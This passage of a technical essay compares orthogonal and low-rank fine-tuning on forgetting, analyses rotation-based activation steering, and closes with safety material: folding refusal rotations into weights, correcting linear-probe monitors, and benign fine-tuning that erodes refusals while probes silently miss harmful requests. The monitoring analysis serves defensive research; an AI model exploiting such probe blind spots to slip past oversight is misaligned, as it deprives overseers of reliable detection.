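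The layer would nevertheless stop working. A neuron responds to the dot product of its weights with the incoming vector, and R turns that vector to an unrelated direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. A neuron that used to match a feature with a cosine of 0.5 would now match it with a cosine of about ±0.016. Shuffling the input coordinates, which is also an orthogonal transformation, would have a similar effect.

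The preserved quantities describe how the neurons relate to one another, but the layer's output depends on how they relate to the vectors they receive from the rest of the network. An input-side rotation changes that relationship. In a similar case, an ablation by He and Cao in effect multiplied trained attention matrices by orthogonal matrices without a matching change elsewhere, and every score fell to zero.

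The random rotation is also a very large change:

```
‖WR - W‖² = 2‖W‖² - 2 trace(W^T W R)
```

The last term is close to zero for a random R, so the change is about 1.41 times as large as W itself, far larger than the changes fine-tuning makes. A defender of orthogonality can still claim that an orthogonal update does less damage than a non-orthogonal one that teaches the model equally much, but only experiments can test that claim.

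### What PEFT-Arena measured

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *PEFT-Arena*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (a base model) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on either 50,000 worked mathematics solutions or 23,000 medical examples. They then measured the gain in the trained subject, on three mathematics tests or eleven medical ones, and the change in a general score. The general score was the average of IFEval (following explicit instructions), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and BBH (varied reasoning tasks).

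The table shows changes in percentage points for Qwen. KeepLoRA is a version of LoRA that keeps its updates away from the directions with the largest singular values, and MiSS is another additive method.

| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Maths | General, after maths | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7,610 | +15.33 | -12.74 | +7.27 | -12.56 |
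| OFT, blocks of 16 | 8.5 | +7.03 | -4.39 | -0.19 | -1.88 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | 17.6 | +11.63 | -2.60 | +2.27 | -4.57 |
| OFT, blocks of 64 | 35.7 | +10.93 | -11.00 | +3.11 | -7.86 |
| OFT, blocks of 128 | 71.9 | +12.47 | -9.99 | +6.04 | -10.08 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.1 | +7.03 | -5.31 | +0.76 | -10.55 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | +7.17 | -7.75 | +1.55 | -10.91 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 | +9.57 | -12.06 | +1.51 | -12.11 |
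| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 | +10.07 | -8.76 | +3.12 | -11.47 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | +5.23 | -3.22 | -0.76 | +0.12 |
| MiSS, rank 64 | 89.0 | +11.63 | -14.20 | +5.54 | -14.25 |

OFT with blocks of 32 gained 11.63 points in mathematics and lost 2.60 on the general tests. Rank-8 LoRA, with slightly more parameters, gained 7.17 and lost 7.75. Full fine-tuning gained the most in mathematics but lost 12.74 on the general tests. Huang and colleagues conclude that OFT offers the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

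In three pairs in the table, both methods learned about the same amount, which allows a fairer comparison. OFT lost less in all three, but by very different margins. In mathematics, rank-4 LoRA and OFT with blocks of 16 both gained 7.03 points, and OFT lost only 0.92 points less. MiSS and OFT with blocks of 32 also had equal gains in mathematics, but OFT lost 11.60 points less. In medicine, rank-32 LoRA gained 3.12 points and OFT with blocks of 64 gained 3.11, and OFT lost 3.61 points less.

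The team includes Qiu, Schölkopf and Liu, who helped invent OFT, and an independent group might have tried to remove the comparison's weaknesses. Each figure comes from a single training run. Every parameter-efficient method used the same learning rate, although Qiu and colleagues had given OFT four times LoRA's rate in an earlier comparison. The rate may have been a poor one for LoRA on these data, since rank-8 LoRA lowered Llama's mathematics score from 27.80 to 24.07, while full fine-tuning on the same examples raised it to 33.90. When Li and colleagues tuned the learning rates, OFT and LoRA scored the same on the trained task, so forgetting should also be compared with tuned rates.

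### Lost abilities or lost formats

Two OFT models, both orthogonal updates of the same base, lost 2.60 points with blocks of 32 and 11.00 with blocks of 64. This difference is weaker evidence against orthogonality than it looks, because most of it comes from one test. On Natural Questions, the model with blocks of 32 scored 24.74 and the model with blocks of 64 scored 2.80, against 26.40 for the base model. The models' other two scores differed by about two points and one point.

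The model may have begun to reason at length where the grader required a short answer, since fine-tuning on mathematics is unlikely to erase nearly all of a model's factual knowledge. The training examples also ran to as many as 8,192 tokens, while the general tests allowed a context of only 1,024. Scores on WinoGrande, a two-choice test where guessing would earn 50%, are consistent with this explanation. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama scored 12% with rank-8 LoRA, 13% with full fine-tuning and 23% with OFT in blocks of 16. Scores so far below chance usually mean that the grader could not find a valid answer.

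Without Natural Questions, the picture for Qwen becomes much more orderly. Averaging only IFEval and BBH gives these losses after mathematics training:

| Method | Smallest version | Second | Third | Largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT (blocks of 16, 32, 64, 128) | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| LoRA (ranks 4, 8, 16, 32) | 4.5 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Full fine-tuning lost 7.0 by the same measure. OFT keeps its lead at every block size, so the advantage does not depend on one erratic test. But OFT's loss more than doubles as the blocks grow, even though all four versions preserve the singular values and the angles equally well, so something else must cause the increase.

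Huang and colleagues ran six further tests, covering programming, commonsense, general knowledge and arithmetic. After mathematics training, Qwen averaged 60.84 on these tests with blocks of 64 and 59.98 with blocks of 32, so the large gap between the two block sizes shrank to less than one point. Rank-4 LoRA averaged 55.93.

On Llama, OFT protected the general score much less. After mathematics training, it lost 11.95 points with blocks of 16 and 16.76 with blocks of 128. Full fine-tuning, which has no constraint, lost 13.20, and LoRA lost between 15.48 and 17.23. Small differences between these losses mean little, because the detailed results list two general scores for the unmodified Llama model, 53.03 and 56.76. An earlier workshop version of the paper by Huang and colleagues calculated the losses after medical training from the higher score, which raises the loss for OFT with blocks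 of 32 from 12.53 to 16.26 points.

### Shrinking the rotation

A trained OFT model can also be turned partway back toward its base model. Multiplying OFT's skew-symmetric matrix Q by a number below 1 makes every angle smaller and leaves the update orthogonal. Huang and colleagues multiplied Q by the square root of a strength between 0 and 1, because for small angles their measure of rotation, 1 - cos θ, grows with the square of Q. These are the scores for Qwen with blocks of 32:

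| Strength | Maths | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 35.30 | 46.97 |
| 0.1 | 43.10 | 48.21 |
| 0.3 | 45.77 | 48.64 |
| 0.5 | 46.63 | 46.93 |
| 0.7 | 47.40 | 45.28 |
| 0.9 | 45.00 | 44.32 |
| 1 (as trained) | 46.93 | 44.37 |

At half strength, the model keeps nearly all of its gain in mathematics and loses nothing on the general tests. In a separate test at strength 0.4, it scored 48.10 in mathematics and 47.53 on the general tests, both higher than the fully trained model's scores. The medical model improved in the same way, to 48.83 and 48.15.

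This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the size of the change matters. Every model in the table has the same singular values and the same angles between neurons, so neither can explain why the general score varies by more than four points. Rotating the finished model back toward the original restores the general score and keeps most of the gain in mathematics. Stopping training early would not give the same result, because the general score tends to fall before most of that gain arrives.

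Shrinking the changes also helps methods that are not orthogonal. When the changes in the rank-8 LoRA model's strongly changed layers were scaled down to match its least changed layer, its mathematics score rose from 42.47 to 44.93 and its general score from 39.22 to 43.11. The same scaling raised the mathematics score of OFT with blocks of 32 from 46.93 to 47.83 and its general score from 44.37 to 46.86. OFT's lead on the general tests narrowed from 5.15 points to 3.75. LoRA's improvement on both measures also suggests that its training settings were not ideal.

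Huang and colleagues also moved the OFT model back along a straight line, W + α(WR - W), whose intermediate points are not exact rotations. At α = 0.3 this gave 43.93 in mathematics and 43.91 on the general tests, worse than the rotation path at strength 0.3. This doesn't establish that the shrunken update has to stay orthogonal, because the two settings shrink it by different amounts. At strength 0.3 the rotation path multiplies the angles by about 0.55, while the straight line keeps only 0.3 of the change.

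It is also strange that the straight-line scores vary by less than one point on either measure between α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, since the line runs from the base model to the trained one. For modest rotations, the two paths should produce nearly the same models. Halfway along the straight line to a 20-degree rotation, for example, vectors in the plane of rotation are only 1.5% too short. Unless the learned rotations were very large, a fault in the straight-line test is a more likely explanation than a benefit from exact orthogonality.

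### The spectral explanation

To explain OFT's results, Huang and colleagues looked at how each method changes a weight matrix in terms of its original singular vectors. If u_i and v_i are the i-th left and right singular vectors of W, and ΔW is the change, they computed

```
retention profile:    | u_i^T ΔW v_i |
adaptation profile:   ‖ ΔW v_i ‖
```

The retention profile measures how much the layer's original response along each pair of directions has changed. The adaptation profile measures the total change in output for each input direction. OFT produced a comparatively smooth retention profile, while LoRA's adaptation profile had sharp spikes. The workshop version describes rotation as a "geometric barrier" to destructive changes.

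They also scored how jagged each retention profile was by comparing each value with the average of its neighbours. Models with more jagged profiles tended to have lower general scores. The rank correlation was -0.62 across 88 models, but only -0.41 across the 76 trained on worked examples, the setting where most forgetting occurs.

For OFT, a well-behaved retention profile follows partly from the algebra. With s_i as the singular value, the Cayley formula gives, for a small Q,

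```
ΔW = W(R - I),     R = I + 2Q + 2Q² + ...
u_i^T ΔW v_i  ≈  2 s_i v_i^T Q v_i + 2 s_i v_i^T Q² v_i  =  -2 s_i ‖Q v_i‖²
```

The first term is zero because v^T Q v = 0 for every skew-symmetric Q. The retention profile therefore does not measure the main effect of a small rotation. This is true whether the rotation helps the model, harms it or is random, so a low value in the profile is not evidence that the model has kept an ability.

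A second explanation concerns activations. Huang and colleagues ran general test questions through the base and fine-tuned models and compared the outputs of selected layers. They removed the best-fitting rotation between the two sets of activations and measured what remained:

```
residual = min over orthogonal R of ‖X_tuned R - X_base‖ / ‖X_base‖
```

The rows of each matrix X are centred activations. At the layer used as the main example, the residual averaged 0.13 for OFT, 0.16 for full fine-tuning, 0.18 for LoRA and 0.44 for PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that retrains the largest singular components. Across 20 models and eight places in the network, the correlation between the residual and forgetting was 0.71.

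Much of this correlation comes from the two extremes, PiSSA, which lost 34.56 points on average, and OFT, which lost 7.81. LoRA had a larger residual than full fine-tuning but lost slightly less, 15.97 points compared with 17.31. The eight measurements from each model are also not independent, so the data amount to 20 cases rather than 160.

The low residual does not follow from OFT's constraint either. OFT rotates a layer's input, which does not preserve the geometry of its output. For example, the weight matrix diag(2, 1) maps the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) to outputs 27 degrees apart. If the inputs are first rotated by 90 degrees, the outputs are 63 degrees apart. OFT's activations kept their arrangement because of what the model learned, and a method without the constraint could achieve the same. The residual is better understood as describing the damage than as causing it, and Huang and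 colleagues call their measurements diagnostics, not a causal theory.

One of the paper's measurements is evidence against the size of the change as the whole explanation. On general questions, OFT moved the output of one MLP matrix by about 9% of its length and LoRA moved it by about 3.5%, yet the OFT models lost less, an average of 11.20 points compared with 15.70. Reducing the distance that activations move helps within one method, but that distance does not predict forgetting across methods, so which changes an update makes must also matter.

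### Length and strong steering

For steering, the corresponding argument is that rotation protects a model's capabilities because it leaves the lengths of activations unchanged. Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They steered seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, toward truthful answers, positive sentiment (on two datasets) or non-toxic text. They edited the residual stream three quarters of the way through each model's layers and compared six methods that brought activations to the same angle from the steering direction, either for each token or on average.

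Their finding that concepts lie mainly in an activation's direction does not imply that an edit should preserve length. Let d be the steering direction, c the cosine between d and the activation h, and v the direction of the part of h perpendicular to d. A rotation to a target cosine γ gives the first line below, and adding just enough of d to reach the same cosine gives the second:

```
h             = |h| (c d + sqrt(1 - c²) v)
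rotation:  h' = |h| (γ d + sqrt(1 - γ²) v)
addition:  h' = |h| sqrt(1 - c²)/sqrt(1 - γ²) · (γ d + sqrt(1 - γ²) v)
```

The two resulting activations point in the same direction, but the addition leaves the part perpendicular to d at its original size, while the rotation shrinks it to keep the activation's length fixed. If h starts perpendicular to d and the target cosine is 0.7, the rotation reduces the perpendicular part to 71% of its size, and the addition makes the activation 40% longer.

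Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated each activation and multiplied its length by a factor k, so k = 1 preserves the length exactly. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's. The second column is the length that plain addition would give an activation that starts perpendicular to d.

| Target cosine | Length after addition | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 | k = 1.2 |
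|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At the strongest setting, making activations 20% longer gave lower perplexity than preserving their length exactly in all 70 test splits. The target behaviour differed by at most 2.5 points across the four lengths. But a model is useless in practice whether its perplexity has risen 83-fold or 152-fold. At a target cosine of 0.3, where the model still works, length made almost no difference. In the usable range, preserving length exactly was neither necessary nor especially harmful, and the angle mattered far more than the length.

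Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity to carry other information alongside the steered concept. In a model with RMSNorm this cannot happen directly, because the extra length matters only when a later block adds its output to the stream. Write N for the normaliser and F for everything between the reader and writer matrices:

```
k h + W_out F(W_in N(k h))  =  k [ h + (1/k) W_out F(W_in N(h)) ]
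```

The next normaliser removes the factor k outside the brackets, and the same step applies to every later block. If every token gets the same k, making the steered stream 20% longer has exactly the same effect as leaving its length unchanged and dividing the output of every later block by 1.2.

This suggests two ways in which extra length could help. First, later blocks receive unfamiliar vectors after a strong edit, and extra length may limit the errors they add by weakening their outputs. Second, it may restore the usual balance between those outputs and the part of the activation that the rotation shrank. The second explanation predicts that the best length is close to 1 for weak edits and well above 1.2 for the strongest. The table roughly fits this prediction, but the tests don't include lengths above 1.2.

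Another comparison in the same paper complicates this account. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token's activation, restoring the original lengths hardly changed the results. Rotating every activation by the same angle also preserves length, but at strong settings it raised perplexity much more than adding the vector did.

In Llama and Qwen models, the activation of the prompt's first token often has a very large norm. Adding a fixed vector therefore barely changes its direction, while rotating by a fixed angle turns it as much as any other activation. Attention in many models relies heavily on that token, so the uneven effect of vector addition, which rotation methods are designed to remove, may sometimes protect the model's capabilities.

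The experiment closest to the random-rotation argument kept the activation's length and target cosine fixed and turned only the rest of the activation, v, toward another direction. Turning v by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) raised perplexity by a further 22% or so and lowered MMLU accuracy by just over one point. The model did worse because the edit disturbed information unrelated to the steering target.

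### Leaving the region of normal activations

*Why Steering Works*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues, offers a different explanation. It assumes that a model's activations on ordinary text lie on or near a thin region of activation space, and that later layers work reliably only on vectors near that region. On this account, an edit does damage when it pushes activations out of the region, whether or not it preserves their length.

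Vectors of a given length form a sphere, and ordinary activations occupy only a small part of it. Rotation may fail at large angles because it can move an activation to a part of the sphere that the later layers never received as input in training. This explanation would fit both Angular Steering's incoherent text on 3-billion-parameter models and Spherical Steering's evasive answers at full strength, since both methods preserved length exactly.

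Xu and colleagues tested the idea by editing Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B with direct weight changes, LoRA corrections and steering vectors, and varying the strength m of each edit. The edits targeted personality traits, power-seeking and a range of other concepts. For each prompt, they took one answer that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. They measured "preference", the model's leaning toward the concept, by the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and "utility", its ability to produce a sensible answer, by their sum.

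They modelled the loss of reliability with a curve that peaks at some strength m0 and falls away on either side:

```
D(m)                  = (1 + (m - m0)² / L)^(-p)
utility log-odds      = A D(m) + B
preference log-odds   = (E m + F) D(m) + G
```

Here L and p control how quickly reliability falls, and A, B, E, F and G are fitted constants. All three kinds of edit gave similar curves. Preference rose almost linearly for small m and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero and declined. The fits were close, with R² (the share of the variation the curve explains) above 0.95 in most cases and 0.83 in the worst.

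Good fits are weak evidence for the proposed cause. The formula has separate values of m0, L and p for positive and negative strengths, so each utility curve has eight adjustable numbers, and many flexible formulas can fit a single smooth hump. Xu and colleagues did not measure how far any activation was from the normal region. Their utility measure is also narrow, because a model that gives a sensible answer in different words assigns less probability to the two prepared answers. The curves do show that greater strength causes more damage for several kinds of edit, none of which is restricted to rotations.

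They also used the analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT, which rewards the preference for a concept while keeping both prepared answers probable. On Gemma with steering vectors, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier objective. It improves the trade-off by changing what the edit learns from, not by penalising distance from any region.

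Aparin and Gaintseva's results also count partly against this account. The lengths of final prompt-token activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vary by only about 8%, so making every activation 20% longer moves it away from the normal range. Yet doing this reduced the damage. A defender of the account could answer that the normal range depends only on the activations' directions, not their lengths.

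In their test with v, turning v toward directions in which activations normally vary a lot raised perplexity by 32% to 43%, while turning it toward random directions raised it by 15% to 21%. If distance from the normal region were the main problem, random directions should do more harm. The result fits better with the view that the high-variance directions carry information the model needs. But each figure averages only two settings, so it would be far more informative to measure directly how far edits of equal angle move activations from the normal region.

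### Training data, place and size

Fine-tuning on worked solutions teaches a model to imitate text that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning instead has the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones, so the training text stays close to what the model already produces. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics this way, forgetting disappeared for every method:

| Method | Maths, from worked solutions | General | Maths, from reinforcement learning | General |
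|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.33 | -12.74 | +12.27 | +1.71 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | +11.63 | -2.60 | +12.60 | +1.93 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.17 | -7.75 | +11.63 | +1.30 |

Unconstrained full fine-tuning gained 12 points here with no loss of general ability, so orthogonality is not necessary for preserving capabilities. On Llama, after reinforcement learning on mathematics, OFT had the largest loss of general ability of the three methods, 2.99 points, though this is smaller than the difference between the two scores for the unmodified model.

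The training data may not fully explain this result. OFT and LoRA used a twentieth of the learning rate they used for worked solutions, and full fine-tuning used a fiftieth, so the weights probably changed less as well. The results for medicine were also less consistent. Qwen lost 3.75 points with full fine-tuning and 4.17 with LoRA, but gained 0.27 with OFT. Natural Questions again accounts for most of that difference.

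OFT also seemed to preserve capabilities better during longer reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts at every mathematics problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. Between steps 200 and 500, the average score across three tests fell by 4.94 points for full fine-tuning, 2.93 for LoRA and 1.46 for OFT. But one of the tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, and the declines on it amount to three problems for full fine-tuning, two for LoRA and one for OFT.

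Which layers are rotated also matters. Fine-tuning with OFT rotated Qwen's later layers much more than its early ones. In the workshop version, Huang and colleagues removed the learned rotations from the last ten of Qwen's 28 layers. The mathematics score barely changed, from 46.93 to 47.03, while the general score rose from 44.37 to 46.07. Randomly removing 40% of the rotation blocks restored more of the general score, to 47.27, but reduced the mathematics score to 44.23. The late rotations therefore seem to have contributed to the drop in the general score without helping much with mathematics.

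KeepLoRA supports the same point without using rotations. By avoiding the directions with the largest singular values, it lost 3.22 points after mathematics training, less than half as much as ordinary LoRA of the same rank. It also gained less from the training, 5.23 points compared with 7.17, which may partly explain why it lost less.

Of the four candidate causes, training data and the size of the change have the strongest support, because altering either one can entirely remove the loss of general capabilities. The location of the change has some support from the layer and KeepLoRA results. Orthogonality may still help a little beyond these. An orthogonal update cannot increase the maximum amount a matrix stretches a vector, which could protect against collapses like the one in which PiSSA reduced Llama's mathematics score to 0.67%. In these data, OFT also preserves capabilities better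 than LoRA at equal gains, but orthogonality may not be the reason, because OFT also multiplies W instead of adding to it, spreads its change over many directions and mixes coordinates only within blocks.

A fair test would vary only orthogonality. For small updates, one could train W(I + M) with the same blocks and three kinds of M: skew-symmetric, which gives an approximate rotation; symmetric, which stretches and shrinks; and unrestricted. After tuning the learning rate for each version, one would compare models with equal gains and equal ‖WM‖, because updates with the same ‖WM‖ move the layer's output by the same average distance when inputs are spread evenly in all directions. The tests of general capabilities would need to accept a correct answer in any format. If the skew-symmetric version still forgot less, that would be evidence that orthogonality itself helps preserve capabilities.

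## What this means for safety training

Suppose a developer applies a rotation at runtime to make a chat model refuse more harmful requests. The developer is considering folding the rotation into the weights before giving the model to customers.

The main benefit of folding a steering rotation into a model's weights is that nobody can leave it out by accident. A rotation applied at runtime works only if every program that serves the model includes the steering code and applies the right angle at the right layers. After folding, every copy of the weights file includes the change, even copies on machines the developer doesn't control. However, anyone who can edit the weights can undo the change.

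One disadvantage of folding the rotation into the weights is that operators can no longer adjust its strength. When the rotation is applied at runtime, an operator can increase the angle for a public chatbot, reduce it for a service used by doctors, and switch the rotation off if it misfires. A folded model has a single angle, so using a different one requires another model file.

The developer also can't keep a rule that applies the rotation only where it is needed, because only a fixed linear map can be folded exactly into the weights. In the table below, the first coordinate of the steering plane is the refusal direction, and the rotation turns activations clockwise by about 53 degrees. The gated version rotates only activations whose first coordinate is positive.

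| Request | Unsteered | Fixed rotation | Gated rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Harmless | (-4, 3) | (0, 5) | (-4, 3) |
| Harmful, in unusual wording | (0, -5) | (-4, -3) | (0, -5) |

Both versions push the first request toward refusal. The fixed rotation also raises the refusal component of the harmless request from -4 to 0, so the model may start refusing it. It moves the third request away from refusal, because a fixed rotation moves activations on opposite sides of the plane in opposite directions.

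Selective Steering's benchmark scores barely changed even without a gate, but Dang and Ngo measured them at the angle that produced the most harmful answers. A safety developer would rotate the activations toward refusal, which could affect answers to harmless questions differently.

### Testing the folded model

An exact fold preserves the steered model's outputs up to rounding, so earlier test results carry over, but only if the tests used the same edit, with the same angle on every token and no gate. To check the fold itself, the developer can run both versions on the same prompts and compare their next-token probabilities. Comparing only the text can mislead, because rounding may reverse a near-tie between two tokens and make the answers diverge from there. The developer needs to repeat the comparison after quantization, which can erase a rotation in a single plane.

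An approximate fold produces an untested model, so it needs new tests. These should include harmful requests unlike those used to fit the edit, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a poison works. They should also cover ordinary tasks, long conversations and tool use.

Before making an edit permanent, a developer should know that its effect is larger than the noise. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports a test of adding a steering direction at every layer to make a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). On 20 prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 23.0 to 16.8 out of 100. That drop could be due to chance, since the standard error of the change was 4.2 points and sycophancy fell on eight prompts but rose on three.

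### Correcting the monitors

Some developers monitor a model with a linear probe, a vector w whose dot product with an activation indicates, for example, whether a request is harmful. Such monitors are becoming more important because people who read a model's written reasoning may miss more than before. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

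Folding can break a probe even when the model's answers are all correct. Suppose a developer trained w on the steered stream x = Ry, where y is the stream before rotation. If the fold changes the matrices after the edit, the model now carries y instead of x. The probe's score was

```
w^T x  =  w^T R y  =  (R^T w)^T y
```

so the monitor must replace w by R^T w and keep the same threshold.

For example, let R be a 90-degree rotation, w = (1, 0), and a positive score mean "harmful". For y = (-3, -4), the steered stream is (4, -3) and the score is 4. Applied to y, the corrected probe R^T w = (0, -1) also gives 4, but the old probe w gives -3, so an uncorrected monitor would let the request through. For the harmless activation (3, 4), the score should be -4, but the old probe gives 3, so the monitor would flag it.

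For a rotation by the angle f in one plane, the error has a simple bound:

```
|w^T R y - w^T y|  ≤  2 |sin(f/2)| · |Pw| · |Py|
```

Here P projects onto the plane, so a probe perpendicular to the plane needs no correction. Safety probes are likely to need one, because developers usually build the plane from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, the same difference the probe detects.

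How a probe must be corrected depends on which matrices the rotation R is folded into. If the fold changes the matrices that come before the edit, probes after the edit stay the same, and a probe w on the earlier stream becomes Rw. If the rotation follows a normaliser, only probes that read the rotated normaliser output change.

Many probes first standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This step doesn't commute with a rotation, for the same reason that a normaliser's gains don't. One therefore has to divide each entry of w by the matching standard deviation and move the means into the threshold before multiplying by R^T.

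No such formula exists for ordinary fine-tuning, and an old probe may or may not still work afterwards. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The old probes missed at most 3% of harmful requests when applied at the last token of the request. In a chat model's input, the request is followed by a few fixed tokens that start the assistant's turn. When applied at the last of these tokens, the old probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in models that had become less inclined to refuse. A monitor that read only this position would have become much less reliable without any visible fault.

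### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Customers often fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own harmless data, and this can undo part of the safety training. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on five ordinary data sets: three of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one of school mathematics (GSM8K) and one of medical exam questions (MedQA). They trained most of the models with LoRA for 200 steps on 1,600 examples. Two language models then judged the answers to 288 harmful requests.

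Of the 138 fine-tuned models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. Training on Alpaca had this effect in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. Training on mathematics or medical questions mostly did not, but GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests with which two of the models complied after training on the instruction data.

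| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0 to 59.0 | 53.5 to 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3 to 33.7 | 40.6 to 70.8 |

LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning, but it changed only the attention matrices and used a different learning rate, so the low-rank form of the update may not be the reason.

The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the old probes separated the two classes as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the position just before the answer, the activations of harmful requests had drifted toward the harmless side. The more the separation there had shrunk, the more compliance had risen (a rank correlation of -0.87 across the 138 models). *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues for a similar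 view on different grounds, saying that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns a recognised harmful request into a refusal.

If the developer folds the rotation into the weights, a customer's fine-tuning may erode it like any other safety training. A rotation applied at runtime stays fixed, but fine-tuning changes the activations it acts on. Even in models that kept refusing, the activations just before the answer moved by a median of 0.84 times the original distance between the two class averages. A plane or gate fitted before fine-tuning may therefore no longer suit the new activations.

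A runtime component can still protect a fine-tuned model very well, but only in copies that run with it. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. A separate safety network, 3–4% the size of the main model, brought the rate below 1% on all 12 held-out data sets and reduced task accuracy by less than one point.

### Does OFT keep safety training better than LoRA?

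Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison in 2025 or 2026. Cao and colleagues tested LoRA and full fine-tuning but not OFT. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compares four parameter-efficient methods, none of them orthogonal. LoRA and IA³, which multiplies activations by learned factors, tended to make models safer, while the other two, which learn a prompt, tended to make them less safe. The results varied so much between base models that only one pairwise difference was statistically significant.

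Indirect evidence on general abilities is mixed. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all the parameter-efficient methods and found that OFT had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and found that LoRA limited forgetting most consistently while staying competitive on the trained task. They measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting Wikipedia text. Methods that preserved singular values and angles more closely did not reliably lead to less forgetting.

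Li and colleagues also undid parts of the change that training made to each model. Restoring the components with the largest original singular values reduced forgetting most, on average, for all six methods, including OFT and HRA. So how a method changes those components may affect forgetting more than whether its update is orthogonal.

Even a clear result on general abilities would not settle the question, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests while its benchmark scores barely change. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) reports that as the amount of harmful material in LoRA training data increased, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 13% to over 62%, while MMLU accuracy stayed near 46%. The probes of Cao and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can keep its knowledge, including its knowledge of what is harmful, and lose only the step from recognising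 a harmful request to refusing it, which MMLU does not test.

OFT's guarantees don't cover that step either, because rotating a layer's input can weaken the layer's response to the refusal direction. Whether OFT does this less often than LoRA has to be tested experimentally.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could fine-tune the same chat models on the same harmless data with both methods, tune the learning rate for each, and compare how often models that learned the task equally well comply with harmful requests. They would also check that the models still give coherent answers, since a model that produces nonsense would otherwise look safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for measuring safety and capability together.

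Such a test needs several runs per setting. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, harmful compliance typically varied by 5 points across three runs that differed only in their random seed, and in one case by 26. A range of 5 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3. With three runs per method, the difference between OFT and LoRA on one model would then have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a gap below 5 points could easily be chance.

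Comparisons of OFT and LoRA also have to vary the training data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, but Cao and colleagues found that the same model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after such training. Longer training or a different safety test could explain the disagreement. The results of comparing OFT and LoRA in only one of these settings might not apply to the other.

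### Other uses of orthogonality in safety work

Several safety methods use an orthogonal matrix or the word "orthogonal" without restricting the update to a rotation. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, use a rotation to decide which weights to freeze. They run harmful prompts with refusals through the model, collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix H, and compute

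```
H H^T  =  U S U^T,      W'  =  W U
```

The columns of the orthogonal matrix U are the directions in which the inputs vary most. The method then freezes the entries of W' that refusals are most sensitive to and fine-tunes the rest.

A safety-trained Llama-2-7B had an average harm score of 53.84 under four kinds of attack after fine-tuning with nothing frozen. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced the score to 33.95, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.43. Freezing 10% in the rotated coordinates reduced it to 14.67.

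The rotation helps here only because it changes what the freezing protects. If nothing were frozen, plain gradient descent on W' would change the model in exactly the same way as gradient descent on W. The update to the unfrozen entries is not orthogonal and can change singular values. The method also needs safety examples, which OFT does not use.

In other papers, "orthogonal" means that an update is perpendicular to something. *SaLoRA* (2025) adds a fixed matrix of the form I - UU^T, which removes the part of a LoRA correction that lies along the model's existing safety features. Because this is direction removal applied to several directions at once, the matrix is a projection rather than a rotation.

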